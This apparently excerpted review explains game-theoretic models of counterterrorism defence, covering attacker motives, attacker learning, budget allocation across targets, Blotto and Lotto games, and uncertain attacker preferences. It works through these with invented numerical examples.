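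The differences for revenge and success both had a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence. A test across all three groups found no significant effect on any weight, which Sri Bhashyam attributes to the failure of the fear story. Correcting for comparing three objectives would require a p-value below about 0.017. The two significant results also largely reflect the same change, because the weights add up to 100 per cent and the weight on reputation barely moved, so a higher weight on revenge meant a lower weight on success.

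The students also rated 15 possible actions from 0 to 100. Those who had read the anger story were more willing to raise their voice at the business partner in private (66 against 43) and to swear at him (55 against 31). They were not detectably more willing to spread rumours about him, and they were just as committed to the bid.

Another problem with the design is that the anger story gives the reader a betrayal to avenge, while the neutral story does not. The students may have given revenge more weight because they had a reason for it, whether or not they felt angry. The experiment therefore supports a link between events and weights better than it supports anger as the explanation. To test the effect of anger alone, a researcher could make some students angry about something unrelated and then give everyone the same story.

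The effect was also small. The weight on revenge rose by 6 percentage points, and revenge remained the least important objective even for the angry students. In the two-target example, an attacker who starts with a publicity weight of 0.4 changes target only if that weight rises by more than 14 percentage points. Sri Bhashyam expects real attackers to feel much stronger emotions than students reading a story, which is plausible, but the experiment cannot show how much further their weights would move.

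### Emotion, risk and limited rationality

In a later review, Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller examined how closely real attackers resemble the fully rational players in most of the models. They concluded that attackers have bounded rationality, meaning that they pursue goals with limited information, limited ability to calculate, and biased judgement. Several findings support the claim that attackers pursue goals. Terrorists use riskier tactics only when these are more effective, and they change targets quickly when security improves. Other findings fit this claim less well. Interviews with people who had failed to carry out suicide attacks found that some had kept to their plans as the drawbacks grew, instead of reconsidering their beliefs. Research on recruitment found that members were ten times more likely to have joined for the social bonds than for the group's ideology.

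Emotions may affect attackers' attitudes to risk as well as the weights. The psychological research in the review found that anger makes people more optimistic and more willing to take risks, and that fear does the opposite. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller therefore suggest modelling leaders who are planning an attack as risk-seeking, and the people who carry it out as risk-averse.

Anger can change which attack an attacker chooses without changing the weight on any objective. Suppose one attack has a 90 per cent chance of causing 50 units of damage and another has a 40 per cent chance of causing 100. The expected damage is 45 units for the first and 40 for the second, so a risk-neutral attacker chooses the first. If anger leads the attacker to value damage by its square, the first attack is worth 0.9 × 2,500 = 2,250 and the second is worth 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,000, so the attacker chooses the second.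 A risk-neutral attacker also chooses the second if anger raises their estimate of its chance of success from 40 to 50 per cent, because they then expect it to cause 50 units of damage.

Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller's review relies mostly on indirect evidence, much of it from experiments with people unconnected to terrorism. They found no direct evidence on how accurately terrorists estimate their chances of success. They also leave open whether a psychologically realistic model would predict attacks better than one that assumes full rationality. Each refinement adds a number the analyst has to guess, and a model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any past attack.

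### When the attacker learns before choosing

Some economists would deny that the attacker's goals had changed. Sri Bhashyam contrasts George Stigler and Gary Becker, who held that people's underlying preferences are stable and only their preferred means of satisfying them change, with Herbert Simon, who argued that new experiences produce new tastes. The two-target example can fit either account. Even with the publicity weight fixed at 0.4, the attacker moves to target 1 if it learns that reprisals would be milder than it had thought, raising the target's survival score from 0.2 to more than about 0.47. Someone who saw only the switch could not tell whether the attacker's priorities or its information had changed.

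Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how much an attacker's learning can matter when its goal stays fixed. Their attacker wants only to complete a successful attack and can carry out only one of two plans. Both sides know at the start that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B a 60 per cent chance. A successful attack on an unprotected target kills a million people. The defender can spend its whole budget on one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split the budget, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000.

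If the attacker can learn nothing more, it chooses B, and the defender should concentrate on B. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, then with probability 0.6 it learns that B would work and uses it. With probability 0.4 it learns that B would fail and tries A, which succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Concentrating on B now saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives in expectation. Splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000, which is 36,000 more. The next table extends the calculation to an attacker who can test both plans and uses A if both would work, assuming the plans succeed or fail independently.

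| Expected deaths | Attacker learns nothing | Attacker tests B | Attacker tests both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new defence | 600,000 | 720,000 | 720,000 |
| Concentrate on A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Concentrate on B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Split the budget | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox swap the success probabilities of A and B in part of their later discussion, but their main result follows from the original figures. Their conclusion that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can test both plans also needs qualifying. The attacker then gives up if neither plan would work, so the chance of an attack falls from 100 per cent to 72 per cent. But every attack that takes place succeeds, so expected deaths with no new defence rise from 600,000 to 720,000.

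Suppose the attacker's test is imperfect but gives the right answer with the same probability whether or not B would work. A prediction that B will fail makes A the better plan only if the test is right more than about 78 per cent of the time. Below that level the attacker uses B whatever the result, and a defence concentrated on B leaves 60,000 expected deaths. Just above it, the same defence leaves 180,000. A slight improvement in the test can therefore triple the expected deaths, because near the threshold the attacker is almost indifferent between two plans that differ greatly in how many deaths the defender should expect.

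The result also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wanted to kill as many people as possible, and could see the defences, would respond to a defence of B by using A, without any research. Expected deaths would be 300,000, compared with 120,000 if the defender had split the budget. The defender would then be right to split the budget because the attacker can see the defences, not because it can test the plans.

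The attacker's learning affects the vulnerability term in the standard risk formula as well as the threat. If the attacker uses B only after a successful test, an attack by plan B always succeeds, so its vulnerability is 1, not 0.6. With no new defence, an analyst who corrected the attack probabilities but left the vulnerability at 0.6 would calculate 480,000 expected deaths instead of 720,000. Brown and Cox make a similar point about an attacker who waits for a day when the chance of success is high. This attacker will attack less often than an impatient one but succeed more often, so the vulnerability depends on the attacker's rule for deciding when to strike.

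### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling estimates

An attacker may also learn from the defender's risk analysis. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker knows the ranking and chooses the middle attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too hard. Any ranking the experts produce is therefore self-defeating, since the attacks they consider most likely never happen.

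An estimate can also be self-fulfilling. If the attacker has little idea which attack would succeed and relies on the defender's analysis, it will attempt whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed. The attack they rank first is then the one that happens. A random ranking would be just as accurate, so an accurate forecast does not prove that the experts knew anything.

Keeping the analysis secret would help in both cases, though new barriers and patrols reveal part of it. Game theory offers another remedy, which is to look for a forecast that gives the attacker no reason to act differently after learning it. The equilibrium in the earlier airport and port game is an example, because publishing both players' probabilities would give neither a reason to change. To make such a forecast, the analyst must know the attacker's goals.

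### Attack records that hide what attackers know

Brown and Cox also show that attack records can lead a defender to focus on the wrong target. In their invented data, the defender sees only the totals in the bottom row, while the attackers know which attackers are well trained.

| Successful attacks | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
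| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed more often with method B than with method A. Method A looks about four times as likely to succeed in the totals only because elite attackers used it far more often. The defender relies on the totals and strengthens protection against method A. If this pushed everyone to method B and each group's success rate with that method stayed the same, the overall success rate would rise from 29 per cent to 49 per cent.

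This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It shows that totals alone are not enough to predict the effect of a defence, but the example is less convincing as a description of attackers. Elite attackers who knew that method B worked 91 per cent of the time are unlikely to have used method A in 1,000 of 1,011 attacks, unless it was cheaper or did more damage. If method A did more damage, strengthening protection against it might still be right. The 91 per cent success rate also comes from only 11 attacks, perhaps chosen because conditions were unusually good.

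### Ezell's objection and the reply

Brown and Cox disputed Ezell and colleagues' claim that there is "no fundamental difference" between conditioning probabilities on present knowledge for terrorism and doing so for natural or engineered systems. Ezell and colleagues advised estimating the probabilities again after each new defence. This accounts for an attacker who reacts to visible defences, but not for one who does private research afterwards.

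Ezell and Collins (2011) defended the original article in *Letter to the Editor*, and Brown and Cox (2011) quoted and rebutted their objections in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. Ezell called it an "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts estimating the probability of an attack consider what terrorists know. He also complained that Brown and Cox had repackaged known limitations, and that their toy examples did not prove their methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim.

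The reply about small examples is correct but limited. Brown and Cox needed only a counterexample to refute the claim that the standard formula works in general. But a counterexample does not show how often the formula misleads in practice, or that the alternatives would do better with thousands of targets and poor data.

Neither side of the argument about knowledge clearly distinguishes what the attacker has learned from what it could learn. An analyst can estimate what the attacker will do without knowing what it has learned. In the example with plans A and B, the defender never finds out the result of the attacker's test, and knows only that the test exists and that B has a 60 per cent chance of working. That is enough to calculate a 60 per cent chance of an attack by plan B and a 40 per cent chance of one by plan A. Ezell is therefore right if analysts know what the attacker could find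 out, but Brown and Cox are right if the attacker has ways of learning that the analysts have not thought of.

They also argued about how well experts predict. Brown and Cox had cited Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting as showing that expert judgements tend to be slightly worse than random guesses. Ezell objected to applying this to the intelligence community and pointed to a military crisis-warning system with standards of 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision. Brown and Cox answered with an evaluation of that system, which found that a naive model could nearly meet those standards by relying on whether a conflict was already under way. Such a model will miss every new outbreak, which is a good reason to distrust the accuracy figures. But neither the forecasting research nor the evaluation measured how well analysts estimate the probability of particular terrorist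 attacks.

### Adding the attacker's learning to a decision tree

Brown and Cox accept that an analyst can model what the attacker may learn, and they suggest using decision trees or game trees. In their example, the tree starts with the defender's choice of where to spend the budget. It then has a chance node for the result of the attacker's test, a decision node for the attacker's choice of plan, and a final chance node for whether the attack succeeds. The analyst solves the tree backwards, finding the attacker's best plan after each test result and then the defence with the lowest expected loss. This gives the same figures as the table and shows that the defender should split the budget, so the tree removes the error when the defender knows what research is possible.

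If the defender is unsure whether the attacker can test B, the tree needs another chance node. Let q be the probability that the test is possible. Concentrating on B then leaves 60,000 + 120,000q expected deaths, and splitting the budget leaves 120,000 + 24,000q. The defender should concentrate on B if q is below 0.625 and split the budget if it is higher. If the doubt is instead about whether the attacker can test both plans or neither, the threshold falls to about 0.23. The defender now has to estimate what the attacker can find out, rather than which plan the attacker will use. This may be easier for an intelligence service to estimate, since research takes time and can leave traces, but it still requires judgement.

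When the defender cannot put a probability on the attacker's research, Brown and Cox recommend a robust choice, the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In the table, that is the split budget, which results in at most 144,000 expected deaths, while concentrating on B could result in 342,000.

They also suggest that a defender could deter attacks by publishing credible information about its countermeasures. Such information may discourage an attack if it makes both plans look worse. But if it helps the attacker tell a good plan from a bad one and the defences are unchanged, their own figures show expected deaths rising from 600,000 to 720,000. An analyst can compare the two kinds of announcement using a tree that includes the attacker's response to each. If the attacker also learns the defender's forecast and acts on it, the forecast and the response depend on each other, so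 the analyst has to solve for both together, as in a game, instead of solving the tree in a fixed order.

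## Dividing a defensive budget in a single round

The simplest game that solves for the defence and the attack together has one round, in which the defender divides a budget among targets and the attacker acts once. The budget may be a number of guards, a sum of money or several kinds of equipment. The analyst lists the targets and states how much losing each one would harm the defender and benefit the attacker. The analyst also needs the probability that an attack succeeds, given the protection at the target and the effort behind the attack.

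### Two targets and one guard

Suppose the targets are worth 10 and 6 and the defender has one guard, who stops any attack on the guarded target. An attack on the other target succeeds. Let c be the probability of guarding target 1. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, the defender wants the smallest loss v for which

10(1 − c) ≤ v and 6c ≤ v, with c between 0 and 1

This is a linear program like the one for the airport and the port. The two losses are equal when 10 − 10c = 6c, so the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.625 and the expected loss is 3.75.

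The attacker solves a corresponding program. If w is the probability of attacking target 1, the defender loses 6(1 − w) by guarding target 1 and 10w by guarding target 2. The attacker makes the smaller of these as large as possible by setting w = 0.375. It attacks the less valuable target more often because the guard spends less time there. An analyst who assumed that attacks are proportional to value would put 0.625 on target 1 and conclude that the guard should never leave it. An attacker who noticed would always strike target 2, and the defender would lose 6.

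### An attacker with different values

Now suppose the attacker values the targets at 4 and 8, the defender still values them at 10 and 6, and both sides know this. The attacker learns c by watching the guard, but cannot tell where the guard will be on the day of the attack. It expects to gain 4(1 − c) from target 1 and 8c from target 2, which are equal at c = 1/3. Below 1/3, it strikes target 1 and the defender loses at least 6.67. Above 1/3, it strikes target 2 and the defender loses 6c. The defender therefore wants c as low as possible without sending the attacker to target 1. At c = 1/3 the loss is 2, compared with 3.75 if the defender had kept the zero-sum probability of 0.625.

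The figure of 2 depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. At c = 1/3 the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, and if it chose target 1 the defender would lose 6.67. Most models of this kind assume that an indifferent attacker does what suits the defender, and the result is called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The defender hardly needs this assumption, because raising c to 0.34 makes the attacker strictly prefer target 2 and increases the defender's loss by only 0.04.

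Misjudging the attacker's values is more dangerous than a tie. The last column below shows how high the attacker's value for target 1 can go before it would switch to that target, if its value for target 2 stays at 8.

| Probability of guarding target 1 | Loss if target 2 is struck | Loss if target 1 is struck | Attacker switches above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 2.04 | 6.60 | 4.12 |
| 0.40 | 2.40 | 6.00 | 5.33 |
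| 0.50 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 13.33 |

At 0.34, an estimate that is 3 per cent too low more than triples the loss. If the defender accepts another 0.36 in expected loss, it can tolerate an error of a third. At 0.625, the attacker's values no longer matter.

The defender gains from the attacker's different goals only because the attacker sees the guarding probability. If neither side could observe the other, the defender would still guard target 1 with probability one third in equilibrium, but the attacker would strike it with probability 0.375 and the expected loss would be 3.75 again. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, proved more generally that a defender who moves first and openly does at least as well as in the simultaneous game, provided the attacker has only one best response to the defence chosen in the simultaneous game.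 They concluded that defenders should generally advertise their investments.

Visibility hurt the defender of the airport and the port because the equilibrium there also left the attacker indifferent, so the condition that the attacker have a single best response was not met. A defender who publishes the odds of a patrol can adjust them slightly to break the tie, but one who builds a barrier at one site or the other cannot.

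### Several kinds of resource

Defensive budgets often cover resources that are not interchangeable, such as guards, cameras and barriers. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) models a defender with several such resources and an attacker who attacks one site or none. An attack on site i causes damage bᵢ if the site is unprotected. Each unit of resource j placed there reduces the damage by aᵢⱼ, until none is left. The defender has Cⱼ units of resource j and places xᵢⱼ of them at site i.

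Protection beyond the point of zero damage is worthless, so the payoff is piecewise linear: it falls in a straight line and then goes flat. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum showed that the analyst can ignore the flat part. Without it, overprotecting a site would produce negative damage, but an attacker would never strike such a site, so the defender cannot profit from the fiction. The expected loss is the same in both versions of the game, and if it is positive the equilibria are the same too. The defender's problem becomes a linear program:

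minimise θ, subject to

θ + (the sum over resources of aᵢⱼxᵢⱼ) ≥ bᵢ for every site i

(the sum over sites of xᵢⱼ) ≤ Cⱼ for every resource j

with θ and all the xᵢⱼ at least zero. Here θ is the damage at the worst remaining site. A second linear program, the dual of this one, gives the attack probabilities and a price for each resource. The two-target example is the case with b₁ = a₁ = 10, b₂ = a₂ = 6 and one unit of guard time. The price of guard time is then 3.75, so a tenth of a guard more would cut the expected loss by 0.375.

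When every resource has some effect at every site, the defender's optimal plan reduces all protected sites to the same damage θ and spends nothing on sites that start below it. For instance, with less than 0.4 of a guard, target 2 gets no protection because the damage at target 1 is still above 6. For a hazard with fixed probabilities, such as flooding, there is instead an optimal plan in which the number of partly protected sites is no larger than the number of resources, and every other site has full protection or none. A defender therefore spreads resources more widely against an attacker than against such a hazard.

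When a defender buys protection in stages, a later purchase can change where the earlier ones should go. Golany and colleagues proved that this never happens with a single resource, but it can happen with two. In their example, two sites face damage of 2 and 1, and the defender starts with one unit of resource A, which is best placed at site 1. Two units of resource B then arrive, and B works much better at site 1 than at site 2. The best plan is now to put all of B at site 1 and move A to site 2, which leaves damage of 0.4 at each site. If A is already fixed in place, the lowest damage the defender can achieve is 0.68. A defender who expects to add a second kind of equipment later should take it into account before installing the first.

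### Effort and diminishing returns

The linear model assumes that the tenth camera helps as much as the first, and it doesn't let the attacker choose how much effort to make. A contest success function removes both restrictions by giving the probability that an attack succeeds as a function of the attacker's effort a and the defence d. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026) surveys the common forms, which are restated here from the attacker's side.

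| Function | Probability that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1 if a > d, otherwise 0 |
| Tullock | a ÷ (a + d) |
| Ratio form | f(a) ÷ (f(a) + f(d)), for some increasing function f |
| Favouritism | 1 if a > d + p, otherwise 0, where p is a head start for the defender |

In the Tullock form, four units of defence against four units of effort cut the attacker's chance of success from 1 to 0.5. Four more cut it to 0.33, and another four to 0.25. Because returns diminish in this way, the best division of a budget is one in which one more unit of money would save the same amount at every target that receives any, and no more than that at a target that receives none. Otherwise the defender could save more by moving money between targets.

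Suppose the attacker puts one unit of effort into each of the two targets, worth 10 and 6. If the defender spends d₁ on target 1 and d₂ on target 2, the expected loss is 10/(1 + d₁) + 6/(1 + d₂). The marginal saving from defence is 10/(1 + d₁)² at target 1 and 6/(1 + d₂)² at target 2. The first 0.29 units should all go to target 1, because until then its marginal saving is above 6, the marginal saving at target 2 when it is undefended. With a budget of 2, the defender spends 1.25 on target 1 and 0.75 on target 2, for a loss of 7.87. Target 1's share falls as the budget grows, from all of a very small budget to 63 per cent of a budget of 2 and about 56 per cent of a very large one.

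*Modeling a Multitarget Attacker‐Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) reports that a poorer defender should still put a larger share of its budget into its most valuable target when the attacker also divides a budget. The rule of equal savings still holds when the attacker moves second, but each saving then includes the change in loss caused by the attacker's response. A defender who assumes that only one target will be attacked, when several may be, suffers higher expected losses. The attacker also spends less on targets that the defender values highly, because they are better protected. This last result comes from regressions on the model's equilibrium investments, not from data on real attackers.

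### When more defence provokes more effort

Zhuang and Bier worked through the attacker's response in detail, with the function

P = a ÷ (10(a + d + c))

where c is the target's security before the defender spends anything. If the attacker values a successful attack at u and each unit of effort costs 1, its best effort is

a = √(u(d + c)/10) − (d + c)

as long as this is positive. For a valuable enough target, the attacker's effort first rises with the defence and later falls. Take u = 500 and c = 1. With no defensive spending the attacker's effort is 6.1 and the attack succeeds with probability 0.086. If the defender spends 11.5, effort doubles to 12.5. A defender who expected effort to stay at 6.1 would predict a success probability of 0.033, but the true figure is 0.050. Further spending wears the attacker down, and at 49 it gives up. Once the defence passes about 36, effort is below 6.1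 and the fixed-effort calculation errs in the other direction. At 49 it would still predict a success probability of 0.011, although the attacks have stopped.

Moving first helps the defender here as well. If both sides choose at once, there is no equilibrium in which the defender spends money and the attacker stays away, because a defender who expected no attack would save the money. In an example without natural hazards, the attacker is less determined (u = 25) and the defender stands to lose 500. In the simultaneous game, the defender spends 1.27 and still expects to lose 2.38 from attacks. If the defender commits 1.5 in advance, it deters the attacker completely.

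### Terrorism against natural disasters

Zhuang and Bier built their model to divide money between terrorism and natural disasters. The rule of equal savings applies across the two dangers, so a defender who funds both should get the same return from the last dollar spent on each.

One example has two targets, which the defender values at 200 and 150 and the attacker at 100 and 3,000. For both players, each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. If target 1 were the only target, the defender would spend 1 unit protecting it from terrorist attack and nothing protecting it from disasters. When target 2 is added, the attacker puts all its effort there, because any effort at target 1 would now cost more than it was worth. The defender responds by spending 0.5 on protecting target 2 from attack and 0.4 on protecting target 1 from disasters. It no longer protects target 1 from attack, even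 though it values that target more.

From results like this, Zhuang and Bier suggested that the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters "may have been misplaced". They limited the point to hardening large numbers of separate targets. Intelligence and border security protect every target at once, so an attacker cannot avoid them by switching targets. The model uses invented figures, and Zhuang and Bier did not intend it to support specific decisions. It gives a reason to doubt the department's priorities but does not estimate how much money to move.

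They also found that a risk-seeking attacker may strike two targets together when neither would be worth attacking alone, and suggested that this might explain the four simultaneous attacks of 11 September 2001. Attackers who care about the total shock, or who expect some attacks to fail, would do the same even if they were not risk-seeking.

### Thresholds and the "warm up" model

All these results rely on diminishing returns from the first unit of defensive effort. Zhuang and Bier accepted that this may not hold if defences need some minimum investment before they become effective. For example, a fence is ineffective if only half of it is built, and a surveillance system is useless until someone is watching the screens. In a "warm up" model, effort achieves nothing until it has covered a start-up amount, after which returns diminish.

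Suppose the two targets, worth 10 and 6, each need 1 unit of warm-up, and the attacker again puts one unit of effort into each. With a budget of 2, an even split is the worst possible plan, because warm-up uses the whole budget and leaves both targets unprotected, for a loss of 16. Putting everything into target 1 reduces the loss to 11. The defender should spend nothing on target 2 until the budget reaches about 3.6. At that point, the best allocation to target 2 jumps from 0 to 1.6, and the allocation to target 1 falls from 3.6 to 2.0.

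The rule of equal savings is no longer reliable. At the even split, spending slightly less at either target would make no difference, so a defender who looked only at small changes might think the spending was pointless. The analyst therefore has to compare whole plans. Buying protection in stages also becomes risky, because a small increase in the budget can call for removing protection from target 1.

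The defender can deter an attacker with less spending if the attacker faces a threshold, such as a start-up cost. In Zhuang and Bier's example with u = 500, the defender had to spend 49 to deter the attacker. If the attacker must also pay a start-up cost of 4 before any attack, it gives up once the defence reaches about 25. Its effort drops abruptly at that point, from about 10 to zero, so the defender would not be able to tell from a record of undiminished attacks that deterrence was close.

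### Colonel Blotto and General Lotto

With the winner-takes-all function, dividing the budget becomes the Colonel Blotto game, one of the oldest problems in game theory. In this game, which Émile Borel described in 1921, two players divide fixed budgets among several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins its value. Any predictable division is easy to beat, so both players randomise. The game is hard to solve because every random division must also add up to the budget.

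A common way round it is the General Lotto game, in which each player has to keep to the budget only on average. Paarporn and Marden give its solution. A defender with budget X against an attacker with budget Y keeps a share of the total value equal to

X ÷ (2Y) if X < Y, and 1 − Y ÷ (2X) otherwise

A defender with twice the attacker's resources keeps 75 per cent of the total value on average, regardless of how many targets there are or what each is worth. This result assumes that each side has to meet its budget only on average, which is an odd assumption for a defender with a fixed number of guards and favours the weaker side. According to Paarporn and Marden, however, the result is close to that of the Blotto game, where the budget is a fixed limit, when there are about ten or more targets.

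The defender of a computer network usually has a harder task, because one breach is enough to compromise the system. In this weakest-link version with n points of entry, the defender does as well as if the attacker's budget were n times as large. With five points of entry, a defender with twice the attacker's resources keeps the system secure only 20 per cent of the time, and it needs ten times the attacker's resources to reach 75 per cent. The attacker puts everything into one randomly chosen point, while the defender spends the same random amount on each point.

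Paarporn, Aghajan and Marden (2025), in *Allocation of Heterogeneous Resources in General Lotto Games*, solved the game for any number of resource types. In one version, the defender must match the attacker in every type at once, for example in resources for dealing with malware, denial of service and social engineering. The outcome then depends on α, the sum of the attacker-to-defender budget ratios. The defender succeeds with probability 1 − α/2 if α is at most 1, and 1/(2α) if it is larger. Suppose the defender has four times the attacker's budget in two types and an equal budget in the third. Then α = 0.25 + 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, and the defender's chance of success is about 33 per cent. Doubling the defender's budget in one of the first two types raises this to 36 per cent, while doubling it in the third raises it to 50 per cent.

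If the players must buy their resources, the defender's mix depends only on the attacker's prices. The defender buys more of the resource types that are cheap for the attacker, regardless of its own prices. Paarporn and colleagues also solved a version in which one type can replace another. Each unit then counts according to its effectiveness, and the problem reduces to the ordinary game with two weighted totals.

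Many defences work against more than one kind of attack. In *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game*, Shojaeighadikolaei and Paarporn (2026) gave the defender a specialist resource that works against one attack type and a generalist resource that works against both. In their example, the attacker has 3 units of type 1 and 1 of type 2, and the generalist resource is 80 per cent as effective against type 1 as against type 2. If the defender has 2 specialist units and 4 generalist units, their formula assigns 45 per cent of the generalist resource to type 1. This gives the defender a 38 per cent chance of success, compared with 29 per cent if all of the generalist resource went against type 2. For more than two attack types, they proved upper and lower bounds on the defender's success. The bounds differed by less than 0.00000003 in a test with five types, but no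 one has yet proved that they always meet.

Bichler and Ghosh (2026), in *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Colonel Blotto Games*, gave the first efficient method for approximating an equilibrium of the original Blotto game, where budgets bind every time. It works for any budgets and any battlefield values, as long as both players agree on the values. They also warn against the shortcut of allowing only whole units and making the units very small. In one game with two battlefields, a player can gain a twelfth of the total value by choosing an amount between the permitted ones, however small the units are, because bidding slightly more than the opponent turns a tie into a win.

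Fast computation depends on the players agreeing about values. *The Complexity of Computing Nash Equilibria in Colonel Blotto Games* (Pollatos and Kontogiannis, 2026) studies games in which players allocate whole units and one player's gain need not be the other's loss. It proves that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with two battlefields, which means that no known algorithm for the problem stays fast as the games grow. This result concerns the worst cases, and the difficulty comes from payoffs that change in several steps as allocations increase. Games in which the players' interests interact in only a few ways remain tractable.

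A security problem may also be easier to solve if only the defender has a budget to divide. *Colonel Blotto with Battlefield Games* (2025) analyses such a game, in which the defender's allocation sets up a further contest on each battlefield, and reports stronger guarantees that an equilibrium exists and can be computed. A visible defence can simplify the problem further, as the two-target example shows. When the defender commits first, the analyst can take each target in turn, find the defence that makes the attacker prefer that target with the smallest loss to the defender, and keep the best result. With n targets and one guard, this takes n small linear programs, however differently the two sides value the targets.

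## Allocating defences when the attacker's goals are uncertain

A defender usually has to choose a plan without knowing which attacker it faces. In the two-target game, guarding target 1 a third of the time keeps the expected loss to 2 if the attacker values the targets at 4 and 8. If the attacker shares the defender's values of 10 and 6, the same plan has an expected loss of 6.67, because that attacker chooses the lightly guarded target 1.

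### Two types of attacker

A contrary attacker values targets 1 and 2 at 4 and 8, and a like-minded attacker values them at 10 and 6. The attacker is contrary with probability q. As before, the attacker can observe only c, the probability that target 1 is guarded. The contrary attacker switches from target 1 to target 2 once c reaches 1/3, and the like-minded attacker switches once c reaches 0.625.

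Below 1/3, both would strike target 1 and the defender would lose at least 6.67. Above 0.625, both would strike target 2 and the loss would be 6c, which is more than 3.75. In between, the contrary attacker strikes target 2 and the like-minded attacker strikes target 1, so the expected loss is

L(c) = q × 6c + (1 − q) × 10(1 − c) = 10(1 − q) + (16q − 10)c

This is a straight line in c, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If q is below 0.625, the line slopes down and the defender should choose c = 0.625, for a loss of 3.75. If q is above 0.625, the line slopes up and the defender should choose c = 1/3, for a loss of 6.67 − 4.67q.

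A defender who revises q from 0.62 to 0.63 should therefore cut the guarding of target 1 almost by half. This change lowers the expected loss by only 0.02, because near the threshold every plan in the range has about the same expected loss. The plans differ much more in the loss from each attacker. At c = 0.625 the defender loses 3.75 to either attacker, while at c = 1/3 the loss is 2 or 6.67, depending on the attacker. If the defender acts on q = 0.63 and the true value is 0.5, the expected loss is 4.33.

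The number 0.625 appears twice because, when q is 0.625, target 1 faces an attack with probability 0.375, the same as in the zero-sum equilibrium. At that probability, the guard is equally useful at either target.

Learning the attacker's type is also most useful when q is 0.625, where it reduces the defender's loss by 1.09. A defender who knew the type before choosing would lose 2 or 3.75, depending on the type, so the information saves 1.75q when q is below 0.625 and 2.92(1 − q) when q is above it.

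The jump also depends on having just two types that are far apart. If the value of c at which the attacker changes target is equally likely to be anywhere between 1/3 and 0.625, the best plan is c = 0.57, with an expected loss of 3.59. Moving the whole range up by 0.01 raises the best c by only 0.005. Decision makers may also accept such in-between plans more readily. Bier, Bonorato and Wang (2013), in *Achieving Realistic Levels of Defensive Hedging*, observe that those who are unsure where terrorists will strike are likely to insist on some hedging.

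### Bayesian games

The two-type example is a small Bayesian game. In such a game, the analyst lists the possible attackers, gives each a probability, works out how each would respond to every defence, and picks the defence with the lowest average loss. John Harsanyi introduced types in the 1960s to model players who do not know each other's payoffs.

The method needs a complete list of attacker types and a probability for each. It gives any type missing from the list a probability of zero, so the plan may leave that attacker's favourite target undefended. A long list also makes the problem hard to solve. The simplest exact algorithm checks every combination of targets that the types might choose. That is four combinations for two types and two targets, but ten billion for ten of each.

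Another objection to the usual solution, a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, is that it assumes both sides hold the same prior probabilities over types and know that they do. Rios and Rios Insua's *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling* calls this unrealistic for counterterrorism, because the two sides would have to disclose their beliefs about each other before anyone could compute the equilibrium. The objection matters little in the two-target game above, where the attacker sees the guarding probability and doesn't need to know q. It matters when the attacker has to guess what the defender has done, or tries to infer the defender's secrets from a visible defence.

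### Goals that the defender has not thought of

A defender can also be unsure of the weights in the attacker's utility function, or may have left out an objective altogether. Wang and Bier (2011), in *Target-Hardening Decisions Based on Uncertain Multiattribute Terrorist Utility*, deal with both problems by adding an unobserved attribute, which stands for anything that matters to the attacker but not to the defender's list. The attacker's utility for target i becomes

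Uᵢ = x₁u₁(i) + … + xₘ₋₁uₘ₋₁(i) + xₘεᵢ

The first m − 1 terms are the usual weighted scores. The last term multiplies the weight xₘ on the unobserved attribute by a score εᵢ, which the analyst draws at random between 0 and 1 for each target. The weights are also random. The attacker chooses the target for which Uᵢ times the chance of success is largest. With enough uncertainty, every target has some chance of being attacked.

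Even a modest weight on an unobserved attribute can greatly increase the expected loss from a finely tuned plan. Suppose the defender is sure that the attacker is contrary, with known scores of 0.5 and 1 for the two targets, but gives the unobserved attribute a weight of 25 per cent. At c = 1/3, the attacker now strikes target 1 three times in four, and the expected loss is 5.5 instead of 2. The best plan guards target 1 with probability 0.44 and has an expected loss of 2.68.

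In *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, Wang and Bier (2012) estimate the weights by asking intelligence experts only to rank targets by how attractive they would be to the attacker. They then use probabilistic inversion to look for a distribution of weights that would reproduce the rankings. They tried this on ten American cities with two invented experts. When the model included only population and expected property loss, the unobserved attribute had an average weight of 31 per cent for one expert and 40 per cent for the other. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reduced these averages to 24 and 18 per cent.

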